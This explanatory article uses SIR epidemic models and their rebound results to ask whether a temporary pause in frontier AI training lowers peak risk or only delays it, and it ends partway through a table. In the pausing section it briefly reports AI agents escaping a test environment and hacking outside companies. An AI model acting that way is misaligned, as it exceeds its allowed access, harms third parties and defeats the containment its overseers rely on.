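# Does a temporary AI slowdown lower the peak of risk or only delay it? The comparison with distancing in epidemics

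## What is being compared, and the terms needed

In an epidemic, the number of infected people rises, reaches a peak and then falls. Distancing, meaning rules or habits that keep people apart, slows the rise. Health officials urged it during the Covid-19 pandemic to "flatten the curve", since a lower peak meant fewer patients needing a hospital bed in the same week. The standard epidemic model, called the SIR model, divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. In this model, distancing that starts and ends early delays the peak but hardly lowers it.

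The capability of AI systems follows a different curve, which has risen for more than a decade and has not come down. Some researchers want to slow the rise for a time, and since autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies have wanted this too. The question is whether holding back frontier training (training the most capable AI models of the day) for a year or two and then resuming would make the worst moment that follows less bad or only delay it. Chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime, so capability may jump once the restraint ends, but people may also use the time to prepare.

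### The epidemic image in writing on AI

The comparison dates back to at least 2023, when Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) credited it to Ajeya Cotra, then an AI analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the comparison, quarantine kept hospitals from being overwhelmed, and slower AI progress would likewise keep change from overwhelming society's capacity to adapt. Samuel describes three routes to AI that can automate the work behind science, technology and the economy. In the first, capability rises sharply over the next two years. In the second, all work on capability stops immediately for 18 years, then resumes, and capability rises sharply over two years. In the third, capability improves gradually over the whole 20 years. Cotra preferred the gradual route. She found the long pause frightening too, because computing power would keep improving throughout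 it, and AI might then advance even faster than it was advancing in 2023.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) uses the same phrase for a policy of speeding up AI development when security and resilience look adequate and slowing it down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht has no such sympathy for a pause, and calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume "in a worse position later on". Both writers apply the phrase to gradual progress and want to avoid a stop followed by a restart. Neither uses the mathematics of epidemics to develop the comparison.

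The politics of slowing AI changed considerably over the same period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, according to Nolan (2026), and 1,324 at the start of August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for a stop, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international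 coordination to pace automated research*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to start without waiting for the government.

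### Frontier training, effective compute and overhang

A modern AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. In later stages, the model is trained on tasks such as programming and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. A frontier training run is this whole process at the largest scale of its time. It uses a great many specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can afford it.

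The same chips also run finished models for customers (inference) and the many smaller experiments researchers use to find better methods. Companies therefore have to divide their computing power, or compute, among these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might disclose the split: 64 percent for research and development on capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers, and small shares for safeguards and other research. A halt to training frees most of that compute for other uses.

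AI progress comes from three sources. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation. Companies spend more on computation. Researchers also find better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute combines all three. It is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and is a rough measure of capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year a company doubles its spending, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and new algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4, or about three doublings.

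Now suppose that the company halts frontier training for that year. Chips improve as before, and the company still doubles the budget for its next run. Research on algorithms slows without large experiments and yields a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The first run after the halt can use 4.2 times (2 × 1.4 × 1.5) the effective compute of the last run before it, so two of the three doublings are available almost at once. An overhang is the capability that developers could quickly add if a restraint were lifted. The catch-up fraction is the share of the lost progress that they regain soon afterwards, here about two thirds. A fraction of 1 would mean a full return to the old path.

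Overhangs also occur outside AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which went very quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name because homes and offices already had many computers, often with modems. In AI the usual worry is about chips, but a restraint can also change what researchers work on. *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?*, an introductory question-and-answer page, suggests that limits on model size might push researchers towards algorithms, and that capability might then jump when the limits are lifted. In that case the factor of 1.5 above would be too low.

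Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress in algorithms then depends partly on models that already exist, so a halt to training that still lets those models do research slows progress less than it would have in 2023.

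### Pausing, pacing and delaying release

A pause is a halt to frontier training for a set time or until some condition holds. The simplest version in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Frontier training would then be impossible, but some progress would continue, since companies might generate and store training data beforehand and human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Single companies have already stopped for short periods. OpenAI paused its own training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its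 next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026). We can't learn much about an industry-wide pause from either case, since rivals were free to continue.

Pacing means holding AI progress to a chosen speed without stopping it. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Methods include limits on inputs, safety gates and direct speed limits. For example, Larsen and Dean would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI building better AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little unless governments use it to put something more durable in place.

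Writers disagree on whether a temporary pause is a form of pacing. The AI Futures Project lists it as the first option for pacing, whereas Amodei and Leicht contrast the two. Cotra's ideal in 2023 was to halt for five to ten years, study the existing models, make them slightly more powerful, and halt again, which falls somewhere between a pause and pacing. How the restraint ends matters for the epidemic comparison. The obvious danger of a pause with a fixed end date is a rebound, meaning renewed growth after a restraint is lifted. But pacing can also leave an overhang if a government ends it suddenly.

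The choice between them is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses the analogy of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not remove the danger.

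A delay in release is a weaker measure than either. The developer finishes training a model but keeps it from the public for a while. This gives outsiders some protection from misuse, but the capability exists, and the developer's own staff can use the model to help build its successor. Anthropic's waiting period, which Häggström quotes, addresses this internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project would go further and bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for that work.

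### Three things that could peak

An epidemic has an obvious peak, but with AI "peak" could mean the highest capability reached, the fastest rate of progress, or the largest shortfall in safety. A temporary slowdown affects each of these differently.

On the first meaning, the answer follows almost directly from the fact that capability does not fall by itself, since developers do not forget how to build a model. A temporary slowdown therefore only delays the final level of capability, unless it causes development to stop at a lower level.

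When Samuel and Leicht speak of flattening a curve, the peak they have in mind is the fastest rate of progress. Lawmakers, security teams and schools need time to adjust to each new level of capability, and a sudden jump gives them none. A slowdown can raise this peak. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists one argument people make against slowing AI, which is that faster work now makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than how long the whole process takes.

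The third meaning requires a second curve, for protection. Protection covers everything that makes a given capability safer, such as alignment methods (techniques for getting a model to act as its developers intend), computer security, institutions and defences against misuse. The risk gap is the amount by which capability exceeds protection. It can shrink while capability is still rising if protection rises faster.

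Samuel's three routes show how much these meanings can differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability rises at a steady rate from 0 to 100 and stops there, while protection starts at 0 and grows by 4 points a year, whatever happens to capability.

| Route | Highest capability | Fastest rise in a year | Largest risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike over the next two years | 100 | 50 | 92 |
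| Pause of 18 years, then a two-year spike | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Gradual rise over 20 years | 100 | 5 | 20 |

All three routes reach the same highest capability. The long pause has the same fastest rise as the immediate spike, but its largest risk gap is as small as that of the gradual rise. If computing power piles up during the pause and the climb afterwards takes one year instead of two, the fastest rise doubles to 100 points a year, the highest of any route, but the largest risk gap grows only to 24. The pause could therefore make the peak worse or much better, depending on whether the peak is measured by speed or by the risk gap.

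The low gap after the pause depends on the assumption that protection grows at full speed while training is stopped. But researchers may make little progress once they have learned what they can from the existing models. If protection grows by only 1 point a year during the 18-year pause and by 4 points a year afterwards, the largest gap after a two-year climb is 74, most of the way back to the gap in the immediate spike. Amodei makes a similar point about real models. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the systems of that time were too weak to be worth studying for alignment, while those of 2026 are a "gold mine of insight".

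Capability and protection also have no common unit, so in practice the size of the risk gap is a matter of judgement. The gap's largest value is only one measure of danger, and another is how long the gap lasts. If protection grows steadily, the gradual route has a small gap for 25 years, while the long pause has a gap for little more than five. Hospital overload can likewise be measured by the worst week or by the number of weeks over capacity.

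## What the SIR model predicts when distancing is lifted early

Epidemiologists usually measure the worst moment of an epidemic by its peak prevalence, the largest share of the population that is infectious at once. They can use the SIR model's exact formula for this peak to work out when temporary distancing lowers it and when distancing only delays it.

### Why infections peak

W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published the model in 1927. Its three groups appear as shares of the population (s, i and r) that add up to 1, and recovered people can no longer catch the disease or pass it on. Three equations give their rates of change:

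ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

The term β s i is the rate of new infections. An infection requires an infectious person to meet a susceptible one, so the rate is proportional to both shares. The factor β combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. Distancing lowers β. The recovery rate is γ, which is 0.2 per day if people stay infectious for five days on average.

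While nearly everyone is susceptible, one case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0, the total number it infects, is β/γ. As people become immune, a case infects only R0 × s others, where s is the fraction of the population still susceptible. Infections grow while R0 × s is above 1 and shrink once it falls below 1, so they peak when s = 1/R0. If R0 is 3, the peak comes when one third of the population is still susceptible.

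Epidemiologists call the point at which infections start to fall the herd immunity threshold. The epidemic doesn't stop there, because the many people who are infectious at the peak go on infecting others. *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (Britton and Leskelä, 2022) reports simulations with R0 = 3 and no intervention, in which infections start to fall after two thirds of people have caught the disease, but 94 percent eventually catch it. Unless distancing is permanent, an epidemic in this model ends only through the depletion of susceptible people, those who can still catch the disease.

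### The peak after lifting

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time from the problem:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s)

Integrating this shows that the quantity s + i − ln(s)/R0 stays constant for as long as R0 does (ln is the natural logarithm). Suppose that distancing ends when the shares are s and i, that s is still above 1/R0, and that contacts return to normal at once. At the coming peak the susceptible share will be 1/R0. The constant quantity has the same value at lifting and at the peak, which gives the height of the peak:

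i_max = s + i − (1 + ln(R0 s))/R0

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, use an equivalent formula. The length and strictness of the distancing do not appear in it. They affect the coming peak only through the values of s and i that they leave behind. Here are the results for R0 = 3:

| Susceptible share at lifting | Infectious share at lifting | Peak after lifting |
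|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no distancing at all) | close to 0 | 30.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 29.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 24.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 13.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 5.2% |
| below 0.33 | any | no rebound |

In the second row, where distancing is lifted early, it has kept infections to 1 percent of people, but the peak afterwards is only half a percentage point lower than with no distancing. In the fourth row, 30 percent have caught the disease and the peak is less than half as high. In the last row, infections fall from the day distancing is lifted.

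The 13.9 percent in the fourth row is the peak after distancing is lifted and doesn't cover the time before. Without any distancing, 18 percent of people would already be infectious when the susceptible share reached 0.70. To keep the infectious share below 14 percent throughout the epidemic, distancing has to start before the susceptible share falls to 0.70.

Pushing infections down further before lifting distancing hardly lowers the peak. If stricter distancing in the second row had left one person in a million infectious instead of one in a thousand, the peak would be 29.4 percent instead of 29.5. It would come about two and a half weeks later, because infections need that long to grow a thousandfold when the infectious period is five days. Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues (2020) state the general rule in *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19*. In a new outbreak,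 a smaller initial number of infections shifts the curve to a later date without changing its shape, and R0 alone sets the height of the peak.

Distancing does not lower the peak if it is lifted early, because almost everyone can still catch the disease. Low case numbers when distancing ends are a poor guide to the later peak, since a few cases soon become many. Anyone who applies this result to a pause in frontier training needs to say what source of risk the pause would leave in place, as distancing leaves people susceptible.

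The formula also assumes that R0 is the same after distancing as before. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales* (2026) covers a virus that becomes more infectious during distancing.

### Simulated and real rebounds

Matrajt and Leung (2020), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Social Distancing Interventions*, tested early and late distancing in a more detailed model of Covid-19 in the Seattle area, with 3.5 million people in ten age groups. They added a group of people who had caught the virus but were not yet infectious, and used survey-based estimates of how much the age groups mix. R0 was 3, and without distancing the epidemic peaked about 100 days after the first case. Distancing started on day 50 or day 80 and lasted six weeks. People over 60 cut their contacts by 95 percent, children by 85 percent, and adults under 60 by 25, 75 or 95 percent, depending on the scenario.

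| Who distances | Delay of the epidemic if distancing starts on day 50 | Fewer cases at the peak if distancing starts on day 80 | Rebound after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-60s only | 2 days | 21% | Minimal |
| Over-60s and children | About 10 days | 45% | Yes |
| All adults | 39 to 41 days | 47%, 91% or 98% | Yes |
| Everyone | More than 50 days | 69% to nearly all | Yes |

(The delays in the last two rows are for a 75 percent cut in contacts among adults under 60. The ranges in the third column run from the mildest cut in that group to the strictest.)

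When distancing started on day 50, the peak's height hardly changed in any of the four cases. Six weeks of distancing for everyone delayed the epidemic by more than six weeks because infections fell during that time and had to grow back.

The largest reductions in the third column can't last. If distancing prevents 98 percent of cases, most people are still susceptible when it ends, and the formula then predicts a large second wave. Matrajt and Leung warn that every one of these strategies can lead to a new epidemic after lifting. They found a minimal rebound in just one case, when only the over-60s distanced, and this strategy also had the smallest reduction. That group is 16 percent of the population and has few contacts, so the epidemic continued among everyone else and the number of susceptible people fell at nearly its usual pace.

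Infections counted as "averted" over a short period may only be delayed. In Matrajt and Leung's model, when everyone began distancing on day 50, cases, hospital admissions and deaths fell by about 90 percent over the first 100 days, even if adults under 60 cut their contacts by only 25 percent. Matrajt and Leung note that the admissions and deaths would probably occur later if the measures ended without a replacement such as widespread testing and contact tracing.

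Bertozzi and colleagues compared two American states at different stages of the epidemic. They fitted the SIR model to deaths up to the end of March 2020, halved R0 for five to six weeks, and then restored it on 5 May. In California, where R0 was 2.7 and few people had caught the virus, halving R0 brought it close to 1 and kept infections low. After 5 May, infections followed the same curve as they would have without distancing, but later. In New York, R0 was 4.1, so halving it still left each case infecting about two others. Infections rose to about 10 percent of the population by mid-April, a quarter of the level without distancing. Because many people had caught the virus by then, the second peak was less steep than the peak without distancing. Distancing did less to reduce the later peak in California because it had held infections down better while it lasted. Bertozzi and colleagues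 call the sudden end of distancing extreme and hypothetical, and did not intend the percentages as forecasts.

Real epidemics have rebounded in similar ways. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, many schools outside Mexico closed after their first case. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) reports that when the schools reopened and someone brought the virus back, almost as many pupils were susceptible as at the outset, and the epidemic was likely to be nearly as large as it would have been without the closure. In Britain, the summer holidays came later in the epidemic, split it into two smaller peaks and considerably reduced the total number of infections.

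When influenza arrived in January 1919, Sydney closed its schools and theatres and made masks compulsory in public places. According to *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*, the authorities lifted most measures on 1 March because there were few cases compared with severe epidemics elsewhere and they decided that the threat had passed. Infections then rose exponentially until controls returned later that month. In American cities the year before, most measures lasted two to eight weeks. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* reports that cities which relaxed them earlier had second waves, and that a strong first wave tended to be followed by a weak second one, partly because fewer people were still susceptible.

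China's sudden exit from its "zero-COVID" policy in December 2022 is an extreme case. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* estimates that infections doubled every 1.6 days, peaked around 23 December, and reached 97 percent of the population within the month. These are model results, and the comparison with 2020 is imperfect because Omicron spread faster than the original virus. But the case shows that a long period of strict control need not leave a population any closer to the end of an epidemic.

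### The best use of a few weeks

If a society can keep up distancing for only a few weeks, there is a best way to use those weeks in the SIR model. Morris and colleagues proved what it is for any R0, recovery rate and length of intervention, assuming that a government knows the state of the epidemic perfectly and can adjust contacts at will, even down to zero.

Under the best plan, the government waits at first and lets infections grow. It then holds them level by adjusting contacts so that each case infects exactly one other person. People keep catching the disease during this phase, so the number of susceptible people falls while the number of infectious people stays constant. In the last phase, the government stops all transmission, and the infectious recover without infecting anyone. Then it lifts all restrictions. If only a short intervention is possible, the best plan is to stop all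 transmission for the whole intervention.

Even after the best plan, infections rebound to exactly the height at which the government had held them. Starting later lowers this second peak, because more people catch the disease first, but it raises the first peak. The best start time is therefore the one that makes the two peaks equal. Morris and colleagues conclude that if no second peak follows such an intervention, the government acted too late.

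For R0 = 3, an infectious period of 14 days and an intervention of 28 days, the best plan cuts peak infections from about 30 percent of the population to under 15 percent. Distancing at a fixed strictness does almost as well if the strictness and starting date are ideal. Stopping all transmission for 28 days cuts the peak to well under 20 percent if it starts at the ideal time.

These gains depend heavily on the date. The best moment to start falls in the period when infections are growing fastest, and a few days make a large difference to how many people are infectious. The four-week stop to all transmission can be worked out with the formula:

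| Start of the four-week stop | Infectious share at the start | Highest share infectious at any time |
|---|---|---|
| A week early | 8% | 23%, after lifting |
| Best moment | 16% | 16%, at the start and again after lifting |
| A week late | Just over 25% | Just over 25%, at the start |
| No intervention | – | 30% |

Starting distancing a week too early or too late loses at least half of the benefit. Starting late is worse, because the high peak has already happened by then. Starting early leaves a large second wave, but it grows more slowly than the first would have, because some people have already caught the disease, and the government can still respond to it. Morris and colleagues add that a delayed second wave can be easier to manage, since hospitals may have expanded and drugs may have arrived by then.

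They also tried adding a weak measure that cuts R0 by 25 percent for the whole epidemic. By the formula, this measure alone would lower the peak from 30 to 19.5 percent. The perfectly timed four-week stop does better, but the mistimed ones in the table do worse. Adding the weak measure to a perfectly timed intervention helps little, but it helps a mistimed one considerably because infections grow more slowly and a week's error matters less.

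Although their own optimum involves waiting, Morris and colleagues recommend control that is "strong, early, and ideally sustained", because real governments have poor data on infections, need time to put measures in place, and are more likely to be late than early. Sustaining control matters because the peak comes back almost in full when strong, early control soon ends.

### When stricter distancing makes the second wave higher

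One might expect stricter distancing always to give a lower peak. For a single temporary intervention this is false. Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, derived a formula that separates the two effects of strictness. For an outbreak that starts with very few cases, the peak after lifting is

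i_max = (peak without distancing) − (1 − R_on/R0) × Δr

R_on is the value to which distancing lowers R0, and Δr is the share of the population that recovers while distancing is in force. Stricter distancing makes the first factor in the product larger but Δr smaller, because fewer people catch the disease and recover during that time.

This example again uses R0 = 3, with distancing that starts when 1 percent of people are infectious. Very strict distancing with R_on = 0.3 makes infections fall immediately. Only about 1.4 percent of the population recovers during it, however long it lasts, and infections peak at nearly 29 percent after it is lifted. Mild distancing with R_on = 1.5 lets infections keep rising to a peak of about 7 percent. If it lasts until that wave is over, which would take months, more than half the population has recovered and the rebound stays below 1 percent.

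Fujiwara and colleagues found that when R0 is 2 and the start and end dates can be chosen freely, the peak is lowest with R_on at about 1.23, a level at which infections still grow at first. They also warn that intervening too strongly or too early can make the second wave higher than the first. *Testing lockdown measures in epidemic outbreaks through mean-field models* (2023) reports the same pattern for a model in which people have a limited number of contacts. As the lockdown became stricter, the first peak fell and the second rose. Beyond a critical strictness, the second peak was the higher of the two, so further tightening raised the overall peak. Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, found a similar pattern in total infections, which were lowest at an intermediate strength when the intervention's start and length were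 fixed.

In these models the strict lockdown does badly because it ends while most people are still susceptible and contacts then return to normal. It may do better than milder measures if a vaccine is on the way or the measures can continue, so the results don't show that governments should prefer mild measures. In *The impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression*, a modelling study of poorer countries, suppression that kept each case to fewer than one new infection on average gave fewer deaths and lower hospital demand than any milder strategy, for as long as countries could keep it up. When suppression ended after six months and contacts returned to normal, the virus came back quickly and the epidemic peaked later. Total deaths could then exceed those under a successful milder strategy.

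Strict early measures can also eliminate a disease, because in a real population the last infectious person can recover without infecting anyone. The SIR equations exclude this, since i gets ever smaller but never reaches zero, which always leaves some infection that could grow again. Morris and colleagues name Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand as countries that succeeded in eliminating the Covid-19 virus locally and then suppressing reintroductions. Their populations were still almost entirely susceptible, so the success lasted only as long as they could stop imported cases from spreading.

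### Delay, a lower peak and fewer infections

Di Lauro and colleagues found that the best time to start a temporary intervention depends on whether the aim is to postpone infections, lower the peak, or reduce the total number of people who ever catch the disease. Distancing delays infections longest if it starts at the first sign of the disease. It lowers the peak most if it starts when the epidemic is well established but still far from its natural peak. It reduces total infections most if it starts shortly before that peak, so that it is in force when the most people are infectious and the susceptible share is close to the herd immunity threshold. It then prevents many of the infections that would otherwise occur after the susceptible share falls below the threshold.

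Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026), in *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, confirmed that distancing must start earlier to minimize the peak than to minimize total infections. They showed that an epidemic with one temporary intervention can take six possible courses. Some have a single peak, which can fall before, at the start of, during or after the intervention. The others have two peaks, the second always after the intervention is lifted. In their main example, R0 is 1.8 and distancing cuts transmission by 30 percent for four infectious periods. The peak is lowest if distancing starts when 12 percent of people have caught the disease, and the two peaks are then equal. Total infections are lowest if it starts when 30 percent have caught it, but the peak is then almost twice as high. The earlier start increases total infections only slightly, from 63 to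 66 percent of people.

The two aims conflict more in simulations by Britton and Leskelä, who assumed R0 = 3 and an infectious period of five days. They compared two strategies with the same total distancing, measured as strictness multiplied by time.

| Strategy | Start | Peak | Total who catch the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distancing | – | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Lockdown timed for the fewest infections | Day 23.6 | 28.9% | 75.8% |
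| Distancing timed for the lowest peak | Day 17.0 | 7.5% | 84.3% |

The lockdown in the second row prevents almost a fifth of the population from ever catching the disease but barely lowers the peak. The strategy in the third row cuts the peak by three quarters, although more people eventually catch the disease.

Britton and Leskelä also tried starting the lockdown a week earlier without changing its end date. The extra week led to 19.7 percent more infections, because fewer people had caught the disease by the time the lockdown ended and a second wave followed. They proved that extending an intervention at the end, by contrast, can't increase the total number of infections.

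All of these results assume that people mix evenly, stay immune after recovery, and return to their old habits on the day distancing is lifted. People may instead keep their distance out of fear when deaths rise, as Bertozzi and colleagues point out, and this would soften a rebound. When Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities, distancing reduced the peak and the total much more if each community began distancing according to the state of its own epidemic than if all began together, because by any common date some communities had finished their epidemics and others had hardly begun. The best starting times for the three aims still came in the same order.

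Which aim should come first depends on what else is going to change. Di Lauro and colleagues advise acting early if better treatments or other measures are likely to arrive during the delay. If not, they advise waiting until enough people have caught the disease for the intervention to lower the peak or the total number of infections.

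## The view that a pause only postpones the rise and makes it steeper

In the SIR model, distancing that ends early does little good, but the peak after it ends is never higher than it would have been without distancing, and infections never grow faster than they did at the start. Many critics of an AI pause make a stronger claim, known as the overhang argument. They say that capability would rise faster after a pause than before it, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime, and that this could leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused.

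### A jump instead of a climb

The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month halt led to a debate in 2023 among people who all thought AI dangerous. Scott Alexander's post *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises it. The debate's organisers could find nobody to argue for a simple six-month halt. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for training their next big model anyway, so the halt might change nothing.

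If a pause did change something, the critics expected it to do harm. Chips would keep improving, and work on algorithms might slow only very slightly. When the pause ended, all the companies would rush to build models that used six months of improvements at once. Gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones, whereas a jump would give them a system far more powerful than any they had seen. Alexander sees a real benefit in the extra time for alignment research and political preparation, but says that a simple pause uses that time poorly because alignment research goes better with advanced models to study. He thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

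Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed pauses altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thinks alignment researchers need advanced models for their experiments, and that theorising before such models existed led the field into dead ends that still confuse it. A pause would limit researchers to the models they already had, and might end in a fast takeoff, a jump in capability so quick that nobody could study one model properly before the next arrived. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that the early theorists got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research has since taken.

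A longer pause should create a larger overhang. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang disastrously, or need ever harsher international pressure to continue.

More recently, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In one, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and its end brings explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. People would also have had no chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control it.

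Bostrom presents these as possibilities and gives no probabilities. His paper's mathematical models of the best date for launching superintelligence leave out the overhang. In them, risk falls as safety research proceeds, and waiting does not speed up later progress. In many of the models, the best choice is to pause for some months or a few years after a sufficiently capable system exists but before it is fully deployed. So he favours some pauses but worries about badly timed or badly designed ones, partly because of the overhang.

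### Leicht's objection to stopping

Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* starts from the claim that AI today has "little to no 'compute overhang'". Developers found the necessary techniques about as early as they could have, so each further advance has to wait for more chips and data centres. This limits the speed of progress and gives people time to deal with risks as they appear. It also means that only large companies, which governments can watch, can build the most capable models.

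He was writing against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction. If the United States paused alone, he argues, computing power, money and talent would move elsewhere, and the same progress would resume there under other people's control. He compares a pause to reshuffling the cards while holding a good hand.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his essay, objects that a pause is meant to provide more time, not to change the conditions under which AI is developed. Leicht answered that the present AI industry would probably not survive a pause. He expects investors to withdraw, some chips to go to other uses, and developers to look for different routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape the notice of people who want a pause. Such a route might not need enormous data centres, in which case the existing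 chips could be far more than it required, and AI would have the large overhang it has so far avoided.

But the same scenario weakens the usual form of the argument. If investors withdraw, manufacturers build fewer chips during the pause, and companies have less money for the first training run afterwards. A critic can't assume both that the industry collapses and that it comes back at full strength with a year's worth of new chips. Other critics don't rely on an overhang. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei rejects a pause for other reasons, including his belief that people can build AI safely.

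### Return to the old path or resumption at the old rate

*Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simplified models of how much lost progress would be recovered after a pause. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve. A company that stops training falls below the curve, and when it resumes it catches up to where it would have been. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause leaves capability one year behind from then on.

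In the return model, the catch-up fraction is 1, so a pause leads to a steep rise and no lasting delay. In the resumption model, the fraction is 0, so a pause causes a lasting delay but creates no overhang and doesn't make the later rise steeper. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but says he does not know where.

He suggests two thought experiments that would help to place it. The first is to imagine that somebody had trained a model in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4 used, and to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 it would have been. If it would have been hardly any weaker, catching up depends on computing power, and a company with enough chips could do it quickly. If it would have been much weaker, catching up also depends on better methods, which researchers would have to find during the pause without large training runs. The second is to ask whether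 a leading company could jump straight to a training run far larger than any before it without wasting most of the extra computation.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why a full return to the old path is unrealistic. Developers learn from each large run, so a very large one goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning revenue, attracting investment and talented staff, and producing useful data. A pause interrupts all of this. It would also postpone an effect that slows progress, since frightening capabilities might lead the public or governments to restrain AI. But Stein-Perlman judges that on balance these effects speed progress up, so after a year without them the industry would come back below its old path.

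Models' help with research has become much more important since he wrote, if Amodei is right about 2026. A pause that also barred companies from using their existing models for research would therefore have a lower catch-up fraction.

The catch-up fraction also determines how much lead a company loses by pausing alone. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the case against a short pause includes both the overhang and the danger that China or less careful companies would catch up while the careful ones waited. In the return model, a company that pauses alone regains its lead soon after it resumes. In the resumption model, it loses lead equal to the length of the pause. A large overhang therefore implies a small lasting loss of lead, so the two objections can't both hold at full strength. A rival could still be ahead for some months in the meantime, which would matter if those months were decisive.

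### A one-year pause in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, or by one power of ten, and that developers halt frontier training for one year. In the six months after the halt, they make the usual six months of progress and also regain 80 percent of the progress they lost.

At the end of the pause they are one power of ten behind the old path, and six months later they are only 0.2 behind. The old path would by then have reached 1.5 powers of ten above the level at which training stopped, so they have reached 1.3. They made all of that progress in half a year, a rate of 2.6 powers of ten a year. At that rate, half a power of ten, roughly a threefold increase in effective compute, takes 2.3 months instead of six. The lasting delay is 0.2 years, or about two and a half months.

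In general, if g is the normal speed, T the length of the pause, c the catch-up fraction and w the time that catching up takes, then

speed after the pause = g × (1 + c × T/w)

lasting delay = (1 − c) × T

With the same one-year pause and six months of catching up, other catch-up fractions give these results:

| Catch-up fraction | Speed after the pause (powers of ten a year) | Time for half a power of ten | Lasting delay |
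|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (resumption model) | 1.0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3 months | 6 months |
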